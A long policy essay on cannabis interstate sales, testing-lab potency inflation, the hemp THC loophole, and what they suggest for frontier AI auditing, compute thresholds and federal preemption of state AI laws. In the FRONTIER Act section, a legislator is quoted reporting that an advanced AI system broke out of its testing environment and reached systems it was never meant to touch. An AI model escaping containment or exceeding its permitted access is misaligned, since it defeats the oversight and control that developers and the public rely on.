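Cannabis businesses can't legally ship their products to other states, but customers can cross state lines to buy them. *Federalism, partial prohibition, and cross-border sales* (Hansen, Miller and Weber, 2020) measured the effect of this cross-border shopping in Washington and Oregon, which legalized at different times. Washington's adult-use shops opened in July 2014. Oregon's began selling on October 1, 2015, and until then the nearest legal shop for people in Portland was across the river in Washington.

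Washington kept records of every legal sale, so the economists could compare sales around that date at shops near the Oregon border with sales at shops elsewhere in the state. Sales at the border shops immediately fell by 36 percent.

The design is persuasive because the change was sudden. Slow trends in taste or income can't explain a drop that began when Oregon's shops opened and was concentrated near the border. A statewide change in Washington would also have affected shops farther from the border.

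Some of the lost customers were surely Oregonians who no longer needed to cross the river. Others may have been Washingtonians who started buying in Oregon, which did not tax these sales for the first three months, while Washington charged a 37 percent excise tax. The 36 percent drop is therefore not a reliable measure of how much Washington cannabis had been going to Oregon. It also applies only to shops near the border, so the statewide loss was much smaller.

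When a state bans or heavily taxes cannabis, some of its customers shop in a more lenient neighboring state. Its licensed shops lose sales, and its residents can still buy the products it meant to keep from them. Carrying cannabis across the state line is a federal crime, but that evidently did not deter many people.

### Residency rules in court

Many states tried to reserve ownership of cannabis businesses for their own residents. In most markets that would violate the dormant commerce clause, which forbids states from favoring local businesses. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the clause protects a trade that Congress has banned.

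Maine required every officer and director of a medical dispensary to live in the state, and defined those terms to include any shareholder. Northeast Patients Group, owned by three Maine residents, ran three of the state's seven dispensaries and wanted to be bought by a company with out-of-state owners. Maine conceded that its rule would be unconstitutional in a lawful market, but argued that there could be no interstate commerce to protect in a federally illegal product.

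The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, rejected that defense over one dissent. Chief Judge Barron (2022) noted in *Northeast Patients Group v. United Cannabis Patients and Caregivers of Maine* that the Supreme Court had described an "established, albeit illegal, interstate market" in *Raich*. Congress had also passed the spending rider year after year, which implied that it expected medical cannabis markets to exist and states to regulate them, but nothing suggested that it also wanted to let states discriminate.

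The Second Circuit reached the same result in *Variscite NY Four, LLC v. New York State Cannabis Control Board* (2025). New York gave extra priority for dispensary licenses to applicants with cannabis convictions under New York law, and the challengers had convictions from California. The majority worried that states would build in advantages for their own residents that would outlast the federal ban. Chief Judge Livingston dissented and called the decision "obviously wrong".

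In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, sided with the dissenters. A Michigan resident had applied through his companies for licenses in Washington, which required six months' residence, and in Sacramento, which had reserved its last ten dispensary permits for applicants with ties to the city. In *Peridot Tree WA, Inc. v. Washington State Liquor and Cannabis Control Board*, Judge Bress (2026) reasoned that the dormant Commerce Clause exists to preserve a national market, and Congress had outlawed the cannabis market. He added that courts that protected trade in cannabis might also have to protect trade in heroin if a state legalized it. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question have also held that the clause does not apply.

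A state's power to favor its residents thus depends on where the state is, as Duane Morris' *Can States Favor Local Cannabis Businesses?* (2026) explains. On February 23, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about Maryland's licensing program. The appeals court had upheld the program because outsiders could qualify by attending certain Maryland colleges, and it did not decide whether the clause covers cannabis. Peridot Tree, which lost in the Ninth Circuit, has since filed a *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asking the justices to settle that question.

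If the dormant Commerce Clause applies to cannabis, a state's ban on imports from other states looks at least as protectionist as a residency rule for dispensary owners. A law blog post on the Maine case, Vanderbilt University's *federal appeals court agrees using residency to award commercial marijuana licenses* (2022), links to an earlier post arguing that state restrictions on interstate cannabis commerce are unconstitutional. On that view, courts could open state markets to out-of-state cannabis without action from Congress. But they would not set a product standard, so a company shipping gummies nationwide would then face the full cost of complying with different state limits.

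Before the April rule, a legal scholar quoted in Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Law Week Jan. 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026) predicted that rescheduling could "take away a lot of the force" of the Ninth Circuit's opinion. That now seems right for medical cannabis, because Congress's ban no longer covers a business that registers with DEA. The court's premise still holds for adult-use cannabis.

### Why Congress has passed no framework

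Voters in Colorado and Washington approved adult-use cannabis sales in 2012. Since then, the industry has grown to tens of billions of dollars in annual sales. It has lobbied Congress steadily, but Congress has neither legalized cannabis nor set a national standard for it.

Partisan division is a major reason Congress has not lifted the federal ban. The House of Representatives voted to remove marijuana from the Controlled Substances Act in 2020 and again in 2022, but only five Republicans supported the first bill and three the second. Neither bill had a realistic chance in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes.

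Party can't be the whole explanation. A Republican administration rescheduled medical cannabis, and a narrower bill to protect banks that serve cannabis businesses had broad support. The House passed the bill 321 to 103 in 2019, with 91 Republicans in favor, and had approved versions of it seven times by the end of 2022, but the Senate never did. Some Republican senators opposed any help for the industry, while some Democrats did not want to help banks before Congress had helped people with cannabis convictions.

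Another explanation is that existing businesses profit from closed markets. A company that has built a factory in each of ten states would lose much of its investment if a rival could supply all ten from Oregon. The Maine case is direct evidence, since a group representing locally owned cannabis businesses joined the lawsuit to defend the residency rule. But the dispensary company on the other side was locally owned too, and its owners wanted to sell to outsiders. Growers in states with a surplus would also gain from open borders. Existing businesses have therefore been divided, which makes it harder for the industry to agree on a bill but doesn't give opponents the power to block one.

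Protecting tax revenue is the weakest of the three possible explanations, because states mostly tax cannabis when a shop sells it. Washington would collect $7.40 on a $20 purchase whether the plant grew in Spokane or in Oregon. States have more reason to fear losing farm and factory jobs, or a federal tax on top of their own. A 2022 Senate legalization bill would have added a federal excise tax of up to 25 percent. Some large producers, however, want to export. Oregon in 2019, California in 2022 and Washington in 2023 passed laws allowing cannabis trade agreements with other states once federal law or policy permits. States that would mostly import have been less eager.

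The cannabis industry mainly asked for bank accounts and ordinary tax deductions, which would ease the conflict with federal law but leave the states' rules alone. All three explanations assume that it was asking for one national rulebook, which it mostly wasn't. Cannabis is therefore poor evidence that Congress ignores businesses that complain about a patchwork of state laws.

The federal government also repeatedly eased the conflict between state and federal law, and each step made it less urgent for Congress to write a full framework. The Cole memorandum and the spending rider removed most of the risk of prosecution, and DEA's April rule removed the tax penalty for medical sellers. That rule may have made a federal framework even less likely, since medical businesses can now operate lawfully under 40 sets of state rules and have less reason to lobby for a single federal one.

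## Cannabis testing laboratories and hemp-derived THC

State limits on THC and contaminants protect customers only if someone measures what is in the product. States generally leave this testing to private laboratories, which cannabis producers choose and pay, and some laboratories have apparently reported the results their clients wanted. Other companies avoided the cannabis rules by selling THC made from hemp, which a 2018 federal law defined loosely enough to cover many intoxicating products. Both workarounds are relevant to frontier AI law, which relies on paid auditors in Illinois and on numerical thresholds in all three states.

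### Why laboratories overstate potency

Stores pay more for flower with more THC, and many won't stock flower below 20 percent. That threshold has no biological significance, but a grower whose crop measures 19 percent may struggle to sell it. Readings vary naturally between samples and methods, so a laboratory can report 21 percent for the same crop without obviously lying.

Growers can compare laboratories and choose the one that reports the highest THC, a practice known as lab shopping. One producer told the magazine Undark that he would send a joint to three companies and use whichever reported the most THC. A laboratory with lower readings loses the client, so growers can put pressure on laboratories without paying bribes. The same pressure applies to safety tests, where a failed result can keep a whole batch off the market. C&EN's *Shopping for cannabis testing labs* (2024) reports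 that some laboratories, after years of complaining to regulators, have sued rivals for allegedly faking results.

Producers as a group may not want accurate tests either. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) models two sellers whose products are equally good. If an accurate test reveals this, they can compete only on price, and their profits fall to zero. An unreliable test sometimes rates one above the other, which lets that seller charge more. This is one reason an industry might tolerate bad testing, though the paper isn't about cannabis.

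### The evidence on potency

Jikomes and Zoorob (2018), in *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically*, compared Washington's six largest laboratories using state records from June 2014 to May 2017. After removing duplicate entries, they published revised figures based on 215,285 test results in an *Author Correction* (2020). Median THC in ordinary high-THC flower was 17.6 percent at the laboratory with the lowest readings and 23.1 percent at the one with the highest. A random result from the highest-reading laboratory had an 82 percent chance of exceeding a random result from the lowest.

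Large differences remained after Jikomes and Zoorob adjusted for the grower, the strain name and the date, which makes it less likely that the second laboratory simply received stronger cannabis. The differences don't prove dishonesty. The laboratory with the highest THC readings also reported the most CBD, which isn't intoxicating, so its high readings could come from its equipment or methods, or from deliberate inflation.

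Zoorob (2021), in *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products*, looked for a more specific sign of manipulation. If laboratories report what they measure, results just above 20 percent should be about as common as results just below it. He tested this on about 143,000 flower samples from Washington and 55,500 from Nevada. Washington had suspended two of its biggest laboratories for testing irregularities during the period, so he also compared those two with the state's largest laboratory:

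| Test results | Jump in frequency at 20% THC |
|---|---|
| Nevada, all laboratories | 43% |
| Washington, all laboratories | 17% |
| Washington's largest laboratory | 1% (not significant) |
| Washington's two suspended laboratories | 47% |
| Largest laboratory, growers who used both | 2% (not significant) |
| Suspended laboratories, growers who used both | 52% |

The last two rows are the most persuasive because they cover the same growers. If growers had bred or selected plants to reach just above 20 percent, the jump should have appeared at the largest laboratory too. Growers could still have sent different plants to each laboratory, and Zoorob says his method can't directly demonstrate improper behavior.

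The Washington data also suggest that lab shopping has limits, because some growers evidently stayed with laboratories that did not give them the highest readings. The state's largest laboratory showed no jump at 20 percent, and in the earlier study the laboratory with the lowest readings handled 41,189 flower samples, compared with 23,133 at the one with the highest.

Neither study could show how much THC the products contained. Schwabe, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Uncomfortably high*, bought 23 flower samples from ten Colorado dispensaries and had an independent laboratory test them. The samples averaged 15 percent THC, while the lowest THC figures on their labels averaged 20.3 percent. Sixteen samples tested more than 15 percent below the lowest figure on their label.

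The sample was small and not random, and one laboratory did all the retesting. Age may also explain part of the gap. *Commercial cannabis product testing*, a study of 74 Colorado products, also found that labels tended to overstate THC, but only flower fell outside the 15 percent variation the state allows. According to an earlier version of the paper, flower can lose THC in storage, so a label might have been accurate when the laboratory tested the crop.

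Differences between state rules don't explain the inflated THC labels, because labels are also inflated in Canada, which regulates cannabis nationally. Only 26 of the 50 legal products in *Comparative analysis of metals, pesticides, mycotoxins, microbial contaminants and THC potency* contained at least 80 percent of the THC stated on their labels, and ten contained less than 70 percent.

### Unreported mold in Massachusetts

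Customers overpay when labels inflate potency, but hidden contamination can make them ill. Assured Testing Laboratories performed about a quarter of Massachusetts's yeast and mold tests between April 2024 and April 2025. It reported ten failures in 17,565 samples, according to the Worcester Business Journal. That rate was one-ninetieth of the state average, according to MJBizDaily's *Massachusetts cannabis regulators catch THC potency inflation in recent sting* (2026).

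The state's Cannabis Control Commission suspended Assured in July 2025. The commission found 544 failing samples that neither Assured nor its clients had reported as failures (Talking Joints Memo, *Mass Cannabis Regulators To Lift Suspension Of Testing Lab*). The records omitted those results or listed them as zero or "not tested". When the commission published its *Public Health and Safety Advisory* in August 2025, the oldest tests were 16 months old, so customers had probably already used many of the products. The commission could have noticed sooner, because laboratories enter their results in a tracking system that it can read.

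Assured settled without admitting or denying the findings, and reopened that September. Its chief executive lost his registration for a year, and the laboratory accepted two years of probation. The fine was $300,000, although the commission's *Second Amendment of the Final Order and Stipulated Agreement* (2026) lists it as $310,000. At the higher figure, that is about $14 for each of the 22,531 products Assured tested in the period, so the two months of lost business may well have cost it more. Assured also had to hire an auditor to review its raw data. The state thus responded to one paid checker's failure by adding a second, but required the regulator to approve the choice.

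### How states check the laboratories

Massachusetts began a more direct check in 2026. The commission tests flower already on sale, so nobody can prepare a special sample. State rules allow the true THC content to be between 75 and 125 percent of the labeled amount. In August, the commission announced that 13 of the first 63 products tested fell outside that range. It stopped their sale until their producers retested, relabeled, reprocessed or destroyed them.

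The commission's *Shelf Audit Notices* publicly names producers, so a producer that shops for a generous laboratory now risks embarrassment and lost sales. But the permitted range is wide. Flower with 15.5 percent THC could be labeled 20.5 percent and still pass, which would clear a store's 20 percent cutoff.

The August results are a baseline and don't yet show that the audits work. Jeff Rawson of the Institute of Cannabis Science, a frequent critic of laboratories, told MJBizDaily that he expected brands to adjust quickly. A second random audit with a much lower failure rate would support that prediction. The commission also plans to test for pesticides, heavy metals and mold.

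Some states run a reference laboratory to check private laboratories' results. Oklahoma authorized one in 2023, but it was still not fully accredited in July 2026, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026). The state also plans to send samples to several laboratories and compare their results, according to the Oklahoma Medical Marijuana Authority's *Quality Assurance Laboratory*. A Massachusetts commissioner wanted a reference laboratory too, but the state lacked the money, according to MJBizDaily's *Massachusetts cops criticize cannabis regulators over THC potency inflation*.

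Even an honest laboratory can give a misleading result if the producer selects the sample. Colorado lets manufacturers select their own. In February 2026, its regulators discussed having laboratories or contractors collect samples instead, according to *Smoke and Mirrors*, a series by ProPublica and The Denver Gazette. Separate rules for stricter testing were planned for July but had not taken effect by late September.

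By then a Colorado company, StayCon, had recalled 49 products contaminated with methylene chloride, a solvent that can cause cancer. Some had first gone on sale more than a year and a half earlier. A private laboratory had found the solvent and told the company and the state six weeks before the recall (Osher, 2026, *Colorado Marijuana Company Voluntarily Recalls Dozens of Contaminated Products*). Private testing can therefore catch dangerous products, but it protects consumers only if someone acts on the result.

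Other states are also finding more problems. Random testing in Missouri led to a recall of moldy joints in September 2026 (Rivas, 2026, *Missouri Marijuana Officials Announce Recall Of Pre-Rolled Joints Following Mold Testing Results*). Maine issued its first recall in 2024 and about a dozen more by July 2026 (Tusinski, 2026, *Why Maine is issuing more cannabis recalls than ever*). Recalls show that regulators are catching contaminated products, but not whether fewer are reaching the shelves. MJBizDaily describes the results of past crackdowns on laboratories as "erratic".

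### How hemp became intoxicating

Hemp and marijuana are both cannabis, and federal law separates them by their THC content. The 2018 Farm Bill legalized hemp, which it defined as cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC by dry weight. Delta-9 is the main intoxicating form of THC. The limit is strict for the plant itself, since a gram of dried flower can contain at most 3 milligrams. Because the limit is a percentage, a heavier product can contain more THC.

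A 4-gram gummy weighs 4,000 milligrams, and 0.3 percent of that is 12 milligrams. A gummy of that size with 10 milligrams of THC is therefore only 0.25 percent THC, and counted as hemp. Yet 10 milligrams is California's limit for one serving of a licensed edible, and twice the Massachusetts limit. If the percentage applies to the whole weight of the product, the limits are:

| Product | Weight | Most delta-9 THC at 0.3% |
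|---|---|---|
| Dried flower | 1 g | 3 mg |
| One gummy | 4 g | 12 mg |
| Pack of 20 gummies | 80 g | 240 mg |
| Can of drink | 355 g | 1,065 mg |

The definition also left out other intoxicating compounds, such as delta-8 THC, as well as THCA, which turns into THC when heated. Laboratories estimate total THC by multiplying the THCA by 0.877 and adding the THC already present. Flower with 0.2 percent delta-9 THC and 20 percent THCA would pass the delta-9 test, but its total THC is 17.7 percent (0.2 + 20 × 0.877), about the same as the median licensed flower at the Washington laboratory with the lowest THC readings. Companies also learned to chemically convert CBD from hemp into THC.

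Gas stations and convenience stores could sell hemp-derived THC products without a cannabis license, even in states where cannabis was illegal. Hemp companies could therefore sell nationally, unlike licensed cannabis companies, and often did so with fewer safeguards.

### State bans and the federal repair

States responded in different ways. Colorado acted early, banning chemically converted hemp products in 2021. Minnesota instead allows certain low-dose edibles and drinks.

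Colorado's ban did not keep converted hemp out of licensed dispensaries, where companies could sell it as marijuana. Weak testing made the ban easier to evade. The Denver Gazette and ProPublica bought 14 vapes from dispensaries and found signs of hemp in three. In May 2026, ProPublica reported that a senior regulator had since admitted in a private meeting that far more converted hemp was on sale than the agency had disclosed.

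Congress rewrote the definition in November 2025, in the law that ended a government shutdown. Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, explains the three main changes:

- The 0.3 percent limit will apply to total THC, including THCA.
- A finished product may contain no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container.
- Products will no longer count as hemp if they contain compounds that the plant can't produce naturally, or natural ones that a company made outside the plant.

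The container limit closes the loophole that let sellers add more THC by making a product heavier. A single gummy with 5 milligrams of THC would contain 12.5 times the limit, regardless of its weight.

The changes were due to take effect on November 12, 2026, but in September Congress postponed most of them until December 11. Only the ban on compounds that the plant can't naturally produce took effect on time (NORML, *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect*, 2026). Some states began their own bans sooner (Morris, *Some states get a head start on upcoming federal hemp ban*, 2026). The main federal limits are not yet in force, so there is no evidence of how well they work.

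Congress could still change course. On November 17, Senators Tim Sheehy and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to regulate hemp products rather than ban most of them. It would raise the THC threshold to 1 percent, set a minimum age of 21, require third-party testing and let states set stricter rules. Three days later, 14 Republican senators urged President Trump to oppose any further delay. An industry group says the new limits would eliminate 95 percent of hemp-derived cannabinoid products and cites economists as predicting the loss of over $30 billion in revenue and over 200,000 jobs. The group has an interest in high figures, but they help explain why the new limits are so contested. A large industry already depended on the gap in the law when Congress closed it, almost seven years after creating it.

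The new federal definition leaves state laws in place. Minnesota could keep allowing its low-dose drinks, but many of them would be illegal under federal law, much like the products in licensed dispensaries. The Sheehy–Klobuchar bill would avoid that conflict for products that met its standards, but its testing requirement could spread lab shopping nationwide if producers could choose their own laboratories.

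### Paid auditors and thresholds in AI law

Frontier developers in Illinois will choose and pay their auditors, much as cannabis producers choose and pay their laboratories. The state's ban on result-based payment would still leave auditors hoping to be hired again, which is the incentive behind lab shopping. The suspended laboratories in Washington and Massachusetts all had state licenses, so California's plan to designate verification organizations would not by itself make those organizations independent of their clients.

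Software security is a closer parallel to AI than cannabis is. *sec-certs* (2023) examines a system in which vendors pay laboratories to certify their products' security, and concludes that this gives laboratories a reason to pass products that should fail. Even so, products certified under more rigorous requirements tended to have fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. The requirements may not have caused the difference, but the finding suggests that certification can be informative even when the vendor pays for it.

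One objection to the cannabis comparison is that frontier AI audits will have few clients, few auditors and much more public attention. Cannabis laboratories test thousands of batches with little attention from outside the industry. Journalists, researchers and rival companies will probably read every Illinois audit summary, and an auditor that missed something serious could lose its reputation. If only a handful of firms are qualified, developers will also have fewer auditors to shop among.

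Public attention is a safeguard, but having few clients could worsen an auditor's conflict of interest. Assured tested for 61 businesses, so it could have lost an average-sized client without much damage. An AI auditor with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left. Outsiders also can't check everything an auditor reports. Anyone can buy a gummy and have it tested, and researchers can likewise test a public model, but they can't test a model used only inside the company or read the redacted parts of an audit. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, so there is no direct evidence yet.

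The hemp definition shows the risk of relying on numerical thresholds. The three frontier AI laws use 10²⁶ computing operations as a proxy for danger, much as the hemp definition used 0.3 percent as a proxy for intoxication. If a developer learned to build an equally capable model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the laws would not cover it, whether or not the developer was trying to avoid them.

For now, AI developers have less reason than hemp companies did to evade a legal threshold deliberately. Staying under the THC limit gave hemp companies access to a national market instead of exposing them to a possible federal crime, while staying under an AI threshold mostly spares a developer paperwork, which is a poor reason to hold back a leading model. A developer also could not escape the $500 million revenue test by splitting in two, because the test counts affiliates. The incentive to evade would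 grow if states added mandatory testing or shutdown powers. California reviews its definitions annually, so it could catch an outdated threshold sooner than Congress caught the hemp problem.

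## Attempts to override state AI law since 2025

Congress took almost seven years to close the hemp loophole, but the House of Representatives voted to suspend state AI laws in May 2025, four months before California enacted the first frontier law. The Senate removed that provision, and a second attempt failed in December. A presidential order followed, and a bipartisan bill has been before House committees since July 2026, but the three frontier laws still stand.

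### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which the House passed on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It made exceptions mainly for laws that removed obstacles to AI or treated it like any other technology. It did not include a federal safety rule to replace the state laws.

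The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need, but each provision has to affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the moratorium so that a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new broadband and AI funding. This also eased the constitutional problem under *Murphy*, because a state could turn down the money and keep enforcing its laws.

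Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress opposing the House version of the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors asked Senate leaders to drop it. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to preserve a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt some laws on child safety and personal likeness, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She abandoned the deal a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

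The margin exaggerates the opposition to overriding state AI laws. Even Cruz voted for removal after the deal collapsed, and many of the 99 senators who voted for removal may have been willing to support an override in some other form.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again that November, when they considered attaching preemption to the defense bill. Because Congress passes that bill every year, measures that would fail alone can pass as part of it. Trump called publicly for a single federal standard, and 36 attorneys general wrote in opposition. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defense bill was not the right place for preemption.

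Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. It also threatened to withhold broadband and other grants from states with such laws. In a provision closer to the subject of the frontier laws, it told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It is doubtful that the commission has that power, since Congress gave it authority over communications rather than AI.

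Attorney General Pam Bondi launched the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. An internal memorandum described in JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* lists possible grounds for the task force's lawsuits, including interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force can't displace a state law by itself because no preemption statute supports it.

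In March 2026, the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations. It urged Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws and to legislate on children's safety, intellectual property and free speech. Under the proposal, states could not regulate AI development, which the White House considered inherently interstate, but they could keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws. The frontier laws regulate development, so states could not keep them under this proposal.

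States continued to pursue AI legislation despite these efforts. A policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. The Illinois frontier bill passed with nearly unanimous support. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat, saying Illinois was "pretty independent".

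### Colorado's AI Act

Supporters of preemption have pointed to Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, more than to any law on frontier AI. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite reservations about its breadth. The act covered AI systems that help make "consequential" decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, education and health care. It required both the developer of a system and the business using it to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it imposed documentation and assessment duties on both.

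Under Colorado's law, if an employer bought software that ranked job applicants, the software company could face liability as well as the employer. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that courts usually find discrimination only after it has happened, and mostly hold the employer or landlord responsible. Colorado instead put duties on the developer before anyone had used the system.

Colorado's AI law was due to take effect in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis called a special session in August 2025 to reconsider it, but legislators could not agree on revisions and only postponed it to June 30, 2026. That December, Trump's executive order named it as an example of harmful state regulation. It was the only state AI law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

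xAI sued on April 9, 2026, asking a federal court to block the law before it took effect. On April 24 the Justice Department joined the case with a complaint of its own. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says this appeared to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The government asked for a declaration that the law was invalid and an injunction against it, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026).

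The department based its argument on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Jenner & Block divides the argument into two claims, that the law compelled developers to discriminate and that it permitted discrimination when the purpose was to promote diversity. The first claim relied on Colorado's definition of discrimination, which included unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. If a ranking system recommended 30 percent of applicants from one racial group and 20 percent from another, a developer worried about liability might adjust the rankings by race to close the gap.

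The lawsuit became much less important when Colorado repealed the disputed rules before July and replaced them with a narrower law on automated decisions, which relies on notices, disclosures and reviews of adverse decisions. The lawsuit's effect on the repeal is hard to judge. Polis had wanted changes since he signed the act, and legislators had delayed it months before the executive order, so federal pressure probably sped up a rollback that had already begun.

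The Colorado case also has little bearing on frontier safety law. Colorado's act regulated a long list of everyday decisions and could reach a small company selling hiring software, while the frontier laws cover a few developers and rare catastrophes. A company could reasonably object to Colorado's act and accept California's, and a court could strike down Colorado's without casting doubt on California's.

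The federal government does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws by early December 2026. Its equal protection argument wouldn't apply to them, because they don't regulate discrimination. It could claim that they burden interstate commerce, but *Ross* made that harder to prove. A free speech claim may be more promising. The December 2025 order directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and the frontier laws require companies to publish their safety frameworks. But courts let governments require many factual disclosures from businesses, so that claim would be uncertain too.

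### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange for preemption.

The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office named several targets, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of a California law on watermarks. The document said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, a term the draft did not distinguish from preemption. State attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards.

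In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks much like those the states require. They would also have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day and, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), audits twice a year. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also have written existing federal AI programs into law.

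Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft the same day, and that labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Key Republicans criticized the draft too.

### The FRONTIER Act

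Seven weeks later, on July 23, the same six sponsors, three from each party, introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would preempt only state requirements on transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting that concern catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the preemption clause targets. California's training data law would probably survive because it doesn't address catastrophic risk.

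The sponsors narrowed the preemption, but they also removed its three-year limit. The two versions compare with the state laws as follows:

| | State frontier laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue last year | Same revenue test | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
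| Outside checks | Annual audit in Illinois | Audits twice a year | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day |
| State laws displaced | – | Laws on AI development | Catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
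| Length of preemption | – | Three years | No end date |

The FRONTIER Act would require more than any state does now. The audit in Illinois checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. The Act would also require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to have a federally licensed assessor judge whether its precautions were adequate. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

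The secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is also broader, because it includes a loss of control that causes no death or injury, which the state laws exclude. In the bill's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, gave a reason for wanting reports of near misses. She said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed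 to touch.

The federal revenue and spending test would cover some companies that are exempt from the states' heaviest duties. For example, a startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years is too small for those duties but would need a framework under the federal test. High AI spending is probably a better sign of danger than high revenue.

State requirements would end as soon as the bill became law, because nothing in the preemption section delays its effect, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California and New York would lose the power to enforce their framework rules that day, and the federal rules might not bind anyone until March 2028.

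The ban on state rules also protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size, while the federal duties begin at 10²⁶ computing operations. Federal officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models below the threshold, as hemp companies learned to sell intoxicating products under a legal limit, states could not require safety disclosures for those models, and only Congress could extend the federal rules to them.

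The preemption may reach less far than the bill's sponsors intended. California officials recommended in November that the state be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap recursive self-improvement. The preemption clause covers disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, so it may not affect either power. The bill makes its own emergency procedure exclusive, but only for federal officials. A court might still decide that a state shutdown order obstructed the federal program. Otherwise, the bill would override state disclosure, auditing and reporting requirements while leaving room for these more forceful powers.

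The clause also bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", but the bill does not define "new". A state could argue that a law in force when the bill passed imposes nothing new. However, the sponsors' summary lists three existing laws, which suggests that the clause is meant to cover them. Congress could avoid years of litigation by naming those laws in the bill.

States would keep a role in enforcement through their attorneys general, who could choose to receive reports and sue for the federal penalties. However, a federal suit over violations of the assessment rules would block or pause a state's suit over the same violations. The bill would also make licensed assessors immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. If an assessor carelessly approved a model that later caused $2 billion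 in property damage, the assessor could lose its license but would owe the victims nothing.

As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to two House committees.

### Arguments for and against preemption

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has made one of the fuller cases for broad preemption. A developer builds a model once for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect regulate everyone. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, some with definitions broad enough to cover ordinary software. Ball worries that they are writing detailed rules for a technology whose uses and harms nobody can yet predict. In September 2025, he proposed suspending several kinds of state AI law for three years, including rules on algorithmic discrimination,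 and requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans.

The argument is strongest for model development and weaker for uses of AI such as hiring, where a state regulates decisions about its own residents. The number of bills is poor evidence of the burden, because most bills never pass. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws in 41 states in 2024, many of them about sexual imagery, political advertising or study commissions.

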